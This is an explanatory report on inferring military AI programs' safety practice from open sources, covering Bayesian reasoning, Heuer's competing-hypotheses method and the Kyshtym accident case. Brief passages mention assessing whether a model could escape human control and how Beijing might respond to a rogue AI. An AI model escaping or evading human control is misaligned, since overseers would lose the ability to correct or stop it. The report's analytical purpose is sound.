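# Inferring the Safety Practice of Secretive State AI Programs from Open Sources

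## What can be known from outside about a secret AI program

Armed forces and intelligence services use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, identify targets, steer uncrewed vehicles and plan supplies, but most publish little about how carefully they test and control it. Outsiders judge this through open-source intelligence, drawing on research papers, patents, purchase records, military writings, laws, speeches, leaks and the careers of the people involved.

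Outsiders usually need to judge the safety of a secret AI program when one state accuses another of carelessness and a decision depends on whether the accusation is true. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that more than 1,300 AI workers called on the United States to slow development in 2026, and that others, including some in the Trump administration, responded, "What about China?" Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, calls this the "but-China" argument. It relies largely on the factual claim that China will press on and take less care. Chinese state media make a similar accusation against the United States. In the Global Times, Chen (2026) wrote in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that senior US policymakers weigh safety against staying ahead of China.

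Thorbecke doubts the premise. She cites an analysis of 857 model releases up to September 2026, which found that developers published a safety report for only 3.6% of them. In the weeks that followed, she notes, Tencent published an 81-page account of the tests on its newest model, and DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether its own model could escape human control. But these companies offer models to the public, and a legislator can learn almost nothing from them about how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, checks a targeting system.

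### Which programs count as secretive

A state program is an AI effort that a government, military or intelligence service runs or directs without publishing its inner workings. The definition covers all forms of government, so it includes classified Western programs.

In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to prepare an intelligence report, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Aircraft were already in the air when officials rechecked the report and called off the interception, according to the summary in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures. CNN reported the incident in September, citing four anonymous sources, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to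 board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026). A Chinese analyst studying official American publications that July would probably have known nothing about it.

Secrecy also varies by subject within one country. The Pentagon publishes figures on how fast it adopts AI. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, which studies the US military's use of AI from open sources, noted the disclosure that over 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, within five months of its launch, and inferred a persistent emphasis on speed from such statements. The PLA is comparatively open about what it wants to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on thousands of purchase notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Yet as of mid-2024 the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, meaning warfare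 rebuilt around AI, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024).

States have reasons to hide accidents. A failure that becomes public shows an enemy a weakness, brings blame at home and makes operators trust the system less. States also have less obvious reasons to hide safeguards. Suppose an air force forbids its drones to fire without a live link to a person. An enemy who knows the rule can disarm the drones by jamming the link. Detailed test results would show an enemy the conditions in which a system fails. A safeguard can also give an attacker access to the system. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao 2026), a paper on Chinese terminology by a Wuhan University scholar, gives emergency maintenance passwords and remote diagnostic ports as examples. So a careful program and a careless one may both keep quiet. An American who takes Chinese silence for neglect because American companies publish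 their safety tests may be mirror-imaging (assuming that another state acts as one's own would).

### What makes a source open

Open sources are materials that anyone can lawfully obtain, including leaked documents once they are public. "Open" describes only access. An engineer's article for colleagues, a press release for foreigners and a stolen slide deck on a news site are all open, though they were written for very different readers. CNN's report on the ship is also open, but nobody outside CNN can question its four sources.

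The open record also changes after publication. Bresnick worked from a copy of the Chinese journal database CNKI taken on 30 March 2023, and he warned that censors could remove whole publications and that authors could censor themselves. An analyst who finds nothing on a subject has to ask whether no one wrote about it or someone removed what was written.

### The parts of safety practice

Safety practice is what a program actually does to prevent harm from its own AI. A program can do one part of this well and neglect another, so "careless" is too coarse a description. Six parts could each leave some public trace.

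| Part | What a careful program does | Traces that could reach the public |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Tries the system in conditions like those it will meet, enemy interference included, and holds it back if it fails | Papers on test methods, test standards, tenders for test ranges and simulators |
| Limits on use | Fixes the tasks, places and targets for which operators may use the system | Directives, doctrine, contract terms, diplomatic statements |
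| Human control | Gives a person the time, information and means to approve, supervise or stop the system | Interface requirements in purchase notices, training manuals, footage of exercises |
| Containment and security | Keeps the system inside its permitted environment and keeps intruders out of the system | Purchases of isolated networks, access rules, reports of intrusions |
| Incident handling | Records failures, finds their causes and changes something afterwards | Reporting rules, sudden groundings, dismissals, leaked inquiries |
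| Staff with authority to object | Lets testers or lawyers outside the development team delay or stop a release | Organisation charts, job titles, resignations, the later careers of people who objected |

Testing probably leaves the most public evidence, because it costs money, needs sites and instruments, and uses methods that engineers like to publish. Authority to object leaves the least. Outsiders can learn from an organisation chart that a test office exists, but hardly ever what happens when its head refuses to sign off.

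Biddle stresses that, in the ship incident, a person was directly supervising the language model when it produced the false finding. Human control therefore failed at the analyst's desk, but it worked later, when officials rechecked the report. The public accounts leave open whether the command allowed analysts to use a chatbot for such a question (limits on use) and whether it changed anything afterwards (incident handling).

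### From stated belief to outcome

Several steps lie between what people in a program think about safety and what happens. Someone in or near the program states a belief, for instance that soldiers should not rely on an untested targeting system. An authority turns the belief into a written rule, and a unit spends money on what the rule requires. Operators then follow the rule on ordinary days, when they are busy and no inspector is present. The outcome may be harm, a near miss or nothing at all.

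There is good evidence of the PLA's stated beliefs. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and closely studied the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. Several writers complain that China lacks standards for testing and evaluation, the checks that a system works as intended and fails safely. Some call for dedicated test sites for uncrewed equipment, and some concede that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. Bresnick does not claim that these writers have influence, and he adds that people who know about the most secret work would be unlikely to discuss it publicly.

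Written rules are easier to find for civilian AI than for weapons. China has a finished national standard for generative AI services, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. CSET's editors caution that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers. Companies have a motive to skirt rules that slow them down, and a military unit under a deadline has much the same motive.

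Outsiders can learn somewhat more from purchasing records. Probasco and colleagues infer the PLA's priorities and ambitions from requests for proposals, the public notices in which a buyer describes what it wants and invites bids. An award notice, which records the winning bidder, also shows that the buyer committed money. Neither kind of notice can establish that the equipment arrived, worked, or was ever used.

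Daily conduct is the most important part of a secret AI program's safety practice and the hardest to observe. Outsiders learn about it mainly from leaks and from people who leave, and only in fragments, such as one analyst's report on one ship.

Outcomes can be highly visible but hard to interpret. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a strike on 28 February 2026 that destroyed a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed over 170 people. US officials told The New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible. Senior officials also said that the Pentagon relied on the AI-based Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets in that campaign. These reports do not establish that Maven chose the school or that a better-tested system would have spared it. The absence of visible accidents is just as hard to interpret, because a program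 without them may be careful, lucky, rarely used or good at hiding them.

Each kind of source bears on only one or two links in the chain, roughly as follows. Research papers and military writings bear on belief, and official statements on the beliefs a state wants others to think it holds. Laws, standards and Party documents bear on rules. Procurement records cover purchases and a little of the belief behind them, since buyers ask for what they think they lack. Leaks, defectors and the movements of researchers give glimpses of conduct. Tests of released models and physical traces of accidents bear on outcomes. Yet commentators often use evidence about one end of the chain to draw conclusions about the other.

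A stated worry may not lead to a safe outcome, because each step between them can fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that a worry becomes a rule, the rule leads to a purchase, the purchase changes conduct, and the conduct produces a safe outcome, each four times in five. The worry would then lead to a safe outcome only about 41 times in 100 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A developer may also take safety measures without publishing evidence of them. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for severe risks but does not publish the results, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), so an outsider who counted its publications would underrate its conduct.

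### Anquan, one word for safety and security

Chinese evidence on belief and rules is also hard to interpret because the word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security. A translator's note in CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* defines safety as protection from accidental harm and security as protection from deliberate harm.

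Translators differ in when they use "safety" and when they use "security". CSET's translator judged "security" the better word for a 2019 standards document, so the English title is *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper*. The draft of the generative AI standard already had an English title containing "security", supplied by its Chinese drafters, but the translator chose "safety" for CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The number of hits for "AI safety" in English translations therefore depends partly on translators' decisions.

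Besides its two dictionary senses, *anquan* has a political one, the security of Communist Party rule. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), the generative AI standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it monthly, and guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list. In the report, Alex Colville disagrees with Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who saw a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers in a safety pledge that Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Colville points out that ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the standards, and infers that *anquan* has the same meaning in the pledge as in the standards.

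That inference was fair for 2025 but looks too strong now. Thorbecke notes that the government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 of September 2026 explicitly adds the risk of losing control of AI. But the older priority remains. Lee discusses an essay from the same month in which Chen Yixin, China's Minister of State Security, set out six categories of AI risk. He began with hostile forces using fabricated video and automated accounts to stir up unrest, and his remedies included stronger Party leadership.

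Zhao proposes a way to tell safety from security that works however *anquan* has been translated. Following the researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, he asks whether the system may harm its surroundings, which is a safety problem, or something in the surroundings may harm the system, which is a security problem. In his example, the makers of a driverless car claim to have covered every hazard, but an attacker gets a false software update past the signature check and changes how the car perceives the road. Reviewers whose papers mention only an "*anquan* problem" may ask whether the hazard list is complete and never ask for evidence about the signature check. Zhao wants Chinese engineers to write *anbao* (安保) for security, but he proposed this only in May 2026, so earlier documents will seldom make the distinction. Outsiders face the same ambiguity in a military tender for "*anquan* testing",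 which may cover only protection against hackers.

### Capability, worry and conduct

In public debate, people regularly confuse three separate questions: whether a program is capable, whether its staff worry about safety, and whether they act on that worry.

Outsiders pay most attention to a secret program's capability, and they misjudge even that. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) lists the usual measures as chips, computing power and data centres, and notes that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior US policymakers in January 2025. Part of R1's gain came from better algorithms, which none of those measures captures. Even a good estimate of capability does not show how careful the program is. A program that is behind may be more dangerous if its commanders field brittle systems early to catch up. The Chinese authors whom Bresnick read want better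 testing partly because soldiers will not use weapons they distrust, so a new test range is good evidence that the PLA wants weapons that work, but weaker evidence that it would hold back an unsafe one.

Bresnick found that many Chinese defence experts are uneasy about systems they cannot explain, predict or control, and fear unwanted escalation. Lee finds little sign in public PLA doctrine of any group that favours restraint. Both findings can be right, because the experts who voice these fears also appear to favour building the systems. Some in Beijing may worry less to begin with. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by cutting the power, shutting down the internet and rounding up whoever was responsible.

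In the United States, too, conduct does not match the worries expressed about AI. The Associated Press article *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (May 2026) reported that senior officers urged caution while the administration pressed for speed. One of the officers it cited was Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads Special Operations Command. An analyst at that command produced the false report on the Chinese ship that spring.

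Direct evidence of how a secret program behaves is scarce, so observers can read a lot into a small fact. As evidence of the Pentagon's agility, an official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Four days leaves little time for testing, but the testing may have begun before the release, or the model may do nothing riskier than draft letters. The speed should count against the Pentagon only to the extent that a careless program would be more likely than a careful one to move that fast.

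## Setting out rival explanations before collecting evidence

An analyst who learns that the Pentagon integrated Gemini in four days, and only then asks what that speed means, can interpret it to fit almost any view of the Pentagon. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes a 1989 experiment in which US Army intelligence analysts made a similar mistake. Working in pairs, they estimated which of three routes an enemy would use to attack, then read 45 reports. Most of the reports were neutral, and the rest supported the two most likely routes equally. The analysts still tended to grow more confident in their estimate, whichever route they had chosen. They usually noticed when a report contradicted their estimate, but they gave it less weight and sometimes took it for enemy deception.

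Analysts can guard against this by writing down the possible explanations, and what each would lead them to expect, before they look at the evidence.

### Question, explanations, predictions

The analyst starts by naming the program and the part of its safety practice at issue. "Does this PLA command test its target-recognition software under jamming before units use it?" is narrow enough that a purchase notice or a journal paper could help answer it. "Is China careless with military AI?" is too broad for any single finding to answer, because it covers many systems and all six parts of safety practice. Outsiders often cannot tell which unit runs a system, so they have to ask about a whole service and accept a vaguer answer.

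The next step is to write down at least three explanations, because calling a command either careful or careless leaves out some likely cases. An imaginary PLA command with target-recognition software may test the software hard and hide the results. It may hand the software to units after little more than the contractor's demonstration. It may test thoroughly whether the software finds enemy vehicles, but seldom whether it mistakes a bus for one. The software may also be a prototype that no unit uses yet, so the command has had little reason to test it for safety.

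The analyst then lists what an outsider would probably see under each explanation. Rough probabilities work better here than words such as "consistent". The figures in this example are illustrative. Each is the chance that an outsider would find the item within two years if the explanation at the top of the column were true.

| What an outsider might find | Tests hard, hides results | Tests performance only | Tests little | Still a prototype |
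|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official statement that people stay in control | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Footage of units using the software in an exercise | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Tender for a test range with jamming | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tender for test scenes with civilian vehicles | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The official statement has no value as evidence because every kind of command would be equally likely to make it. The footage would nearly rule out a prototype but provide no evidence about testing. The list also helps the analyst decide where to search. The analyst is unlikely to find a tender for civilian vehicles, but one would be more informative than anything else in the table.

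### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability under one explanation divided by its probability under another. The tender for a jamming range has a ratio of 5 (0.5/0.1) for hard testing over little testing, but only 1.25 (0.5/0.4) for hard testing over testing for performance alone.

To revise a belief, the analyst multiplies the odds by the ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

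This is a form of Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. An analyst who considers only hard testing and little testing, and thinks them equally likely, starts at odds of 1 to 1. The jamming tender moves the odds to 5 to 1, or 83% for hard testing. If the analyst instead starts with all four explanations at 25% each, the same tender raises performance testing to 33% and hard testing to only 42%, about half the figure reached when two explanations were left out.

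The starting odds matter as much as the likelihood ratio. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) gives a medical example. One woman in 100 in a screening group has breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women who have it and 9.6% of those who do not, a likelihood ratio of about 8. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do 95 of the 990 women without it. A woman who tests positive therefore has an 8 in 103 chance of having cancer, just under 8%. When a researcher put the problem to 100 physicians, 95 gave answers roughly ten times too high.

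Nobody knows what share of military AI programs are careless, so analysts have no base rate to start from. The best they can do is state their starting belief and show how the conclusion would change with a different one.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed the best-known procedure for comparing explanations. He described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote for colleagues between 1978 and 1986. Niemoczynski (2025), in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, calls his work "widely influential".

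Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes an eight-step method. The analyst lists the possible explanations, then the evidence and arguments, and puts them in a matrix with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. After removing evidence that fits every explanation, the analyst tries to disprove each explanation instead of looking for support. Finally, the analyst checks how much the conclusion depends on a few items, reports the likelihood of every explanation, and names future events that would change the judgement.

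Heuer calls evidence "diagnostic" when it helps to tell the explanations apart. A high temperature shows a doctor that a patient is ill but hardly helps to identify the illness. In a made-up example about whether Iraq would retaliate for a 1993 US bombing, Heuer gives no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statements, since Saddam might promise restraint and then attack. He does give weight to more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents, because they would be more likely if Iraq were preparing an attack. Heuer's matrix normally holds pluses and minuses, but he also suggests entering the probability of seeing each item of evidence if the explanation were true, which makes it a table of likelihoods like the one above.

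Heuer also distinguishes an unproven explanation from a disproved one. A state might stage safety work to impress foreigners, and a well-run deception would leave little evidence of itself, so he would keep that explanation until a systematic search had found no evidence for it. But a perfect deception would fit any finding, so the analyst should also write down what would count against the deception explanation. One example would be dull technical papers on testing in Chinese journals that few foreigners read, since a state trying to impress foreigners would have little reason to fake them.

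Heuer warns that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and he recommends using a group of analysts with different backgrounds. AI models can also help. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 988 sets of facts from real cases, without the experts' conclusions, and asked them for hypotheses worth investigating. An AI judge compared the answers in pairs. Three models ranked above the hypotheses in the experts' reports, but only one did on safety investigations, the cases closest to this problem. The effect of structured analytic routines varied from model to model.

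### Does the technique improve judgement?

Intelligence agencies adopted the technique long before anyone tested it properly. The US government called it highly effective in a 2009 handbook but cited no evidence, as Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) point out in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. They ran a randomised trial with 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom learned the technique and had to use it. Each analyst read about a captured man from an imaginary region with four tribes. The analysts knew the size of each tribe, how common 12 traits were in it, and which of those traits the man had, so the researchers could compare the probabilities they gave each tribe with those from Bayes's theorem, which gave 46% for the most likely tribe.

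Analysis of competing hypotheses did not make the analysts more accurate. Their average error was 0.26 with the technique and 0.21 without it, and random answers would have scored 0.33. The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial is better evidence that the technique failed to help than that it did harm. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), a study of the same analysts' written work, reports that 36% of those who used the technique chose the right tribe, compared with 33% of the others.

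The technique did help analysts see which evidence mattered. Their ratings of how useful each trait was had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, against 0.17 in the other group. But this did not lead them to better probabilities. One likely reason is that only 12% of them used the sizes of the tribes as starting odds, against 52% of the others. Heuer's steps do not call for starting odds.

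Another weakness is the technique's standard scoring rule, which counts only the evidence against each explanation. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, an explanation with four strong points in its favour and one strong point against it ranks below an explanation with only one weak point on each side. Under this rule, a program with a long record of visible testing and one bad leak could look less careful than a program about which outsiders know almost nothing. In practice, only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule.

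Other experiments had similar results. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used vaguer evidence, closer to what analysts handle. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, using information from informants of varying reliability. The technique brought no advantage. Cheikes and colleagues gave 24 people 60 pieces of evidence about an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa, and the technique reduced bias only in those without experience as analysts. The experiment could not measure accuracy because investigators never established the cause of the explosion.

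Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared Heuer's technique with a method that applies Bayes's theorem directly. Karvetski and Mandel report that users of Heuer's technique tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence. An analyst of Chinese sources could easily make that mistake when several newspapers reprint one article.

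Participants in these experiments received the explanations ready-made, so the results do not show whether the technique helps people think of explanations they would have missed. Helping them do so may be the technique's main use for outsiders who study secret programs.

Simple corrections after the fact worked much better. The analysts who used the technique gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to 177% on average, and the others' added up to 154%. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's figures to add up to 100% and then averaged all 50 analysts, which cut the error by 61%. Averaging two or three people gave most of the benefit of averaging. Part of that benefit is smoothing, since averaging random answers also reduced their error. But averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, which it did not do for random answers.

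Training may help too. Mandel gave 43 analysts a short lesson in laying out problems as counts of people, as in the cancer example, and their probability estimates became more consistent with Bayes's theorem. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found less bias in both professional risk analysts and students after a 40-minute session. But everyone in that experiment took the training, so practice with the test may explain some of the improvement.

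On this evidence, an analyst of a secret program should keep Heuer's list of explanations and his matrix, but replace the count of minuses with probabilities. Two or three people should fill in the matrix separately, each adjust their final probabilities to add up to 100%, and then average the results.

### The arithmetic of silence

Outsiders usually hear of no accidents in a secret program, and they disagree about what this means. Heuer lists four reasons why an analyst may not see the evidence that an explanation predicts: the event did not happen, nobody could normally observe it, someone is hiding it, or nobody has looked. The likelihood ratio shows how much it matters which reason applies.

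Suppose a careless program has an accident in a given year with probability 0.6, a careful one does with probability 0.2, and the analyst initially thinks the program is 50% likely to be careless. If 5% of accidents become public, the chance of hearing nothing is 0.97 for a careless program (1 − 0.6 × 0.05) and 0.99 for a careful one (1 − 0.2 × 0.05). The likelihood ratio is 0.97/0.99, about 0.98, so hearing nothing lowers the probability of carelessness only to 49.5%. If 80% of accidents become public, the ratio is 0.52/0.84, about 0.62, and the probability falls to about 38%.

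An analyst has to estimate how likely an incident is to be detected before reading silence as a sign of care or of concealment. Saying "we would have heard" implies a chance near 80%, while saying "they hide everything" implies one near 5%.

A longer period without publicly known accidents helps the analyst less than one might expect. The next table gives the analyst's probability that a program is careless after one and after ten such years, assuming for simplicity that accidents in different years are independent. In the last row, the analyst does not know whether 5% or 80% of accidents become public and considers the two rates equally likely.

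| Share of accidents that become public | Belief in carelessness after one silent year | After ten silent years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49.5% | 45% |
| 80% | 38% | under 1% |
| 5% or 80%, equally likely | 45% | 41% |

If accidents usually became public, ten years without a reported accident would almost clear the program. But an analyst who is unsure how often they do would still put the chance that the program is unsafe at 41%, because the long silence is also evidence that accidents stay hidden. By the tenth year, this analyst should be about 90% confident that only 5% of accidents become public.

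Silence can even point towards carelessness. Suppose that careful programs disclose 80% of their accidents and careless ones only 5%. A year with no reported accidents then raises the probability that a program is careless to 54%, and news of an accident lowers it to 16%. If both kinds of program were equally open, the same news would raise it to 75%. An analyst who compares an American program with a Chinese one therefore needs to estimate the openness of each separately. Similarly, if the PLA's newspaper never mentions a topic, the analyst needs to estimate how likely the paper would have been to cover it.

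The chance of detection depends on the kind of accident and on who could report it. Neighbours notice an explosion, and foreign instruments may record it. A false finding about a ship's cargo produces no such signal, and the public learned of the American case only because four people spoke to CNN. Analysts can roughly estimate the chance of detection from past accidents that stayed secret for a time, but this will make a state look more open than it is, because it leaves out the accidents that are still secret.

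## Checking the method on a known case: the 1957 nuclear accident in the Urals

Analysts can test a method of inferring safety practice on a program whose real practice outsiders now know. A good example is the Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym, in the southern Urals, where a tank of radioactive waste exploded in 1957. The Soviet government hid the accident until 1989. Before then, several groups of Western scientists tried to work out from open sources what had happened, and they reached incompatible answers from much the same evidence.

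### Medvedev's article and its reception

Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet geneticist in exile in London, brought the accident to public attention almost by chance. His article for the British magazine New Scientist, *Two decades of dissidence* (Medvedev, 1976), was about scientists who had opposed the Soviet government, and it mentioned a disaster he dated to 1958 as one source of their discontent. He wrote that the nuclear industry had for years buried reactor waste in shallow ground in the Urals, and that the waste overheated and erupted "like a violent volcano". Strong winds then carried radioactive dust for hundreds of miles. By his account, hundreds of people died, and the authorities evacuated many villages only after people there showed signs of radiation sickness.

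Medvedev had assumed that Western experts already knew the story. But Sir John Hill, chairman of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, told a reporter that it was "rubbish" and "a figment of the imagination". Medvedev wrote a book in reply, *Nuclear Disaster in the Urals*. In a review of the same name, Patterson (1979) recalls that British and foreign media widely repeated Hill's remarks. The Soviet side also denied the story, according to *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* (The Press, 1977).

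American officials were more guarded. In a memo of February 1977, W. K. Benson of the US government's energy research agency wrote that the agency knew of no Soviet atomic installation near Blagoveshensk, the town Medvedev had named, which lies west of the mountains. Benson thought Medvedev might be unsure of the location, and expected little more than rumours to come out of such a secret program. The memo is in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*.

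Medvedev got the place and the year wrong, and he wrongly blamed nuclear reactions in the buried waste. Sceptics could fairly doubt the details of a second-hand story, but Hill rejected the event itself. Mistakes of this kind are about as common in true rumours as in false ones, so they gave little reason to doubt that an accident had happened.

### From trees, deer and lakes to a region

Medvedev next looked for evidence in Soviet journals that any Western library could obtain. He had an advantage over other readers because he knew whose papers to look for. In 1958 a former professor of his had offered him a job at one of the secret stations that studied the effects of radioactivity on the region. He refused because staff had to accept a ban on publishing, but he knew some of the people who went. Patterson describes how their names vanished from the journals and came back only in the late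 1960s, when censorship relaxed.

These scientists worked in radioecology, the study of how radioactive substances move through soil, water and living things. They called the contamination "experimental" and never gave its location. But they had to give doses, species and the sizes of the contaminated areas to report their results, and Medvedev worked from those details.

The doses made him doubt that these were experiments. In one case, radiation had killed whole stands of mature trees, and younger trees within three years. The damage was worse on the windward side of the forest, as it would be if a radioactive cloud had caused it. Researchers spreading radioactive material over a test plot would have no reason to destroy a forest, and the wind would make little difference to their results. The papers also described far more strontium-90 in lakes, soil and animals than any responsible scientist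 would release on purpose. Strontium-90 is a long-lived product of nuclear fission that plants and animals absorb much as they absorb calcium.

The animals and lakes then gave a rough size for the area. Stanley Auerbach, an ecologist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, explained the same reasoning to American regulators in a briefing recorded in the NRC's *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979). Soviet scientists had reported on 21 contaminated deer. Deer range widely, and these were presumably part of a larger population, so the contaminated land had to be extensive. Three lakes kept appearing in the papers, with areas from about 4.5 to 20 square kilometres. The highest contamination was 3.4 millicuries (thousandths of a curie, a unit of radioactivity) per square metre. One square kilometre at that level would hold 3,400 curies, and Auerbach doubted that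 anyone who knew what they were doing had put so much there deliberately.

Finally, Medvedev inferred the location from the plants and animals that the authors named. These species pointed to Chelyabinsk Province, east of Kyshtym, where the secret plutonium plant Chelyabinsk-40 stood.

Any one of these papers could have described an odd experiment, but Auerbach told the regulators that his group had found at least 115, all dealing with essentially the same area. Dozens of ecologists would be likely to spend years studying one strangely radioactive district after a large accident, and very unlikely to do so otherwise, so the likelihood ratio in favour of an accident was high. Soviet scientists had already presented work of this kind at a conference in Geneva in 1971, and nobody asked a question about it. According to Patterson, Sir John Hill chaired that session.

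Lev Tumerman, a scientist who emigrated to Israel in 1972, also gave an eyewitness account. He had driven from Chelyabinsk to Sverdlovsk, and about 100 kilometres from Sverdlovsk a sign told drivers not to stop for the next 20 or 30 kilometres and to go as fast as they could. He saw no villages, fields or herds on either side, only the chimneys of destroyed houses. He gave these details to Soran and Stillman, who published them in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (1982), and he carefully separated what he had seen from what he had heard. People had told him that an explosion at a military nuclear plant had killed or injured perhaps hundreds, but nobody knew what had exploded. Soran and Stillman date the drive to 1960, while an Oak Ridge report, *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, 1979), dates it to 1961. The discrepancy does not affect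 the value of his account.

### The Oak Ridge study

Auerbach and two colleagues went on to review more than 150 Soviet papers, by Soran and Stillman's count. Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach (1980) estimated in *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident*, published in Science, that the contaminated zone held between 100,000 and 1,000,000 curies of strontium-90, and that only a small part of it might have travelled through the air. They dated the accident to the winter of 1957–58 and thought the authorities had resettled people from an area of 100 to 1,000 square kilometres. The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'* quotes further estimates from the Science article that at least 25 to 100 square kilometres were heavily contaminated, that the whole affected area could exceed 1,000, and that the most likely cause was a chemical explosion of high-level waste from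 a military plutonium plant.

The cause of the accident was the hardest part to infer. Fresh reactor waste contains roughly as much caesium-137 as strontium-90, but the Soviet papers implied over 100 times more strontium. In May 1979 Auerbach told the regulators that the isotope ratios in the lakes seemed to rule out Medvedev's explanation, a release from a store of long-lived waste. A year later he and his colleagues had a better explanation, that the plant had probably extracted the caesium before storing the waste. The ratios that had counted against a waste explosion turned out to be the best clue to what was in the tank. Russian scientists have since confirmed the extraction, and a 2017 paper by Akleyev and colleagues, quoted in Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters*, attributes the shortage of caesium to it.

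The Oak Ridge team could not attribute all the contamination to one event, and wrote that its exact nature would remain uncertain until the Soviet Union released more information.

Soran and Stillman objected that Oak Ridge had followed Medvedev's approach and "not surprisingly" arrived at his conclusions. They had a point, since two readings of the same journals are not independent evidence. But the isotope argument was new, and it corrected Medvedev on the cause. The Oak Ridge scientists may also have seen secret intelligence, which would undermine the case as a test of open sources. At the briefing, one commissioner pressed Auerbach on this. Auerbach found the question difficult but said that classified information had not changed what he was about to present.

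### Sceptics who trusted the engineering

William Stratton and three co-authors, among them Harold Agnew, the former director of the Los Alamos weapons lab, published the main sceptical article in Science in 1979, and Understanding Society quotes its arguments. They thought an explosion in a waste tank was "most improbable", because engineers know precisely how much heat the waste gives off and can design reliable cooling. They suggested that the radioactivity was fallout from one or more large nuclear weapons that the Soviet Union tested on Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island group more than 1,000 miles to the north. They also found it hard to believe that no more than one person would have discussed the contamination of such a large area in detail in over 20 years.

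Officials at the US Department of Energy reasoned similarly. In January 1978 Under Secretary Dale Myers wrote to Congressman Morris Udall that the department could not conceive of a credible accident in which radioactive waste exploded. Myers had no concrete information about Soviet waste management but assumed, in an early example of mirror-imaging, that it had been much like America's, with modern steel tanks for the most dangerous liquids.

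Stratton and colleagues were right that cooling a tank is straightforward, but they wrongly treated the existence of a good design as evidence that the plant had built it and kept it running. Their argument from silence also worked only if Soviet citizens were very likely to talk and the Western public was very likely to hear them, but the people who did talk mostly spoke to the CIA.

### Los Alamos and the Hanford analogy

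Medvedev's claims were relevant to American plans for nuclear waste, so the Department of Energy asked Los Alamos for an analysis. Diane Soran and Danny Stillman, a co-author of the 1979 article, started with the Hanford site in Washington State, where the United States made its plutonium. Hanford's technology was already established when the Soviets started building their plant in 1947, and the US government had published a general account of the bomb project in 1945. Soran and Stillman therefore assumed that the Soviet plant was largely a copy, and used information about Hanford to fill gaps left by informants, maps and a biography of the physicist Igor Kurchatov.

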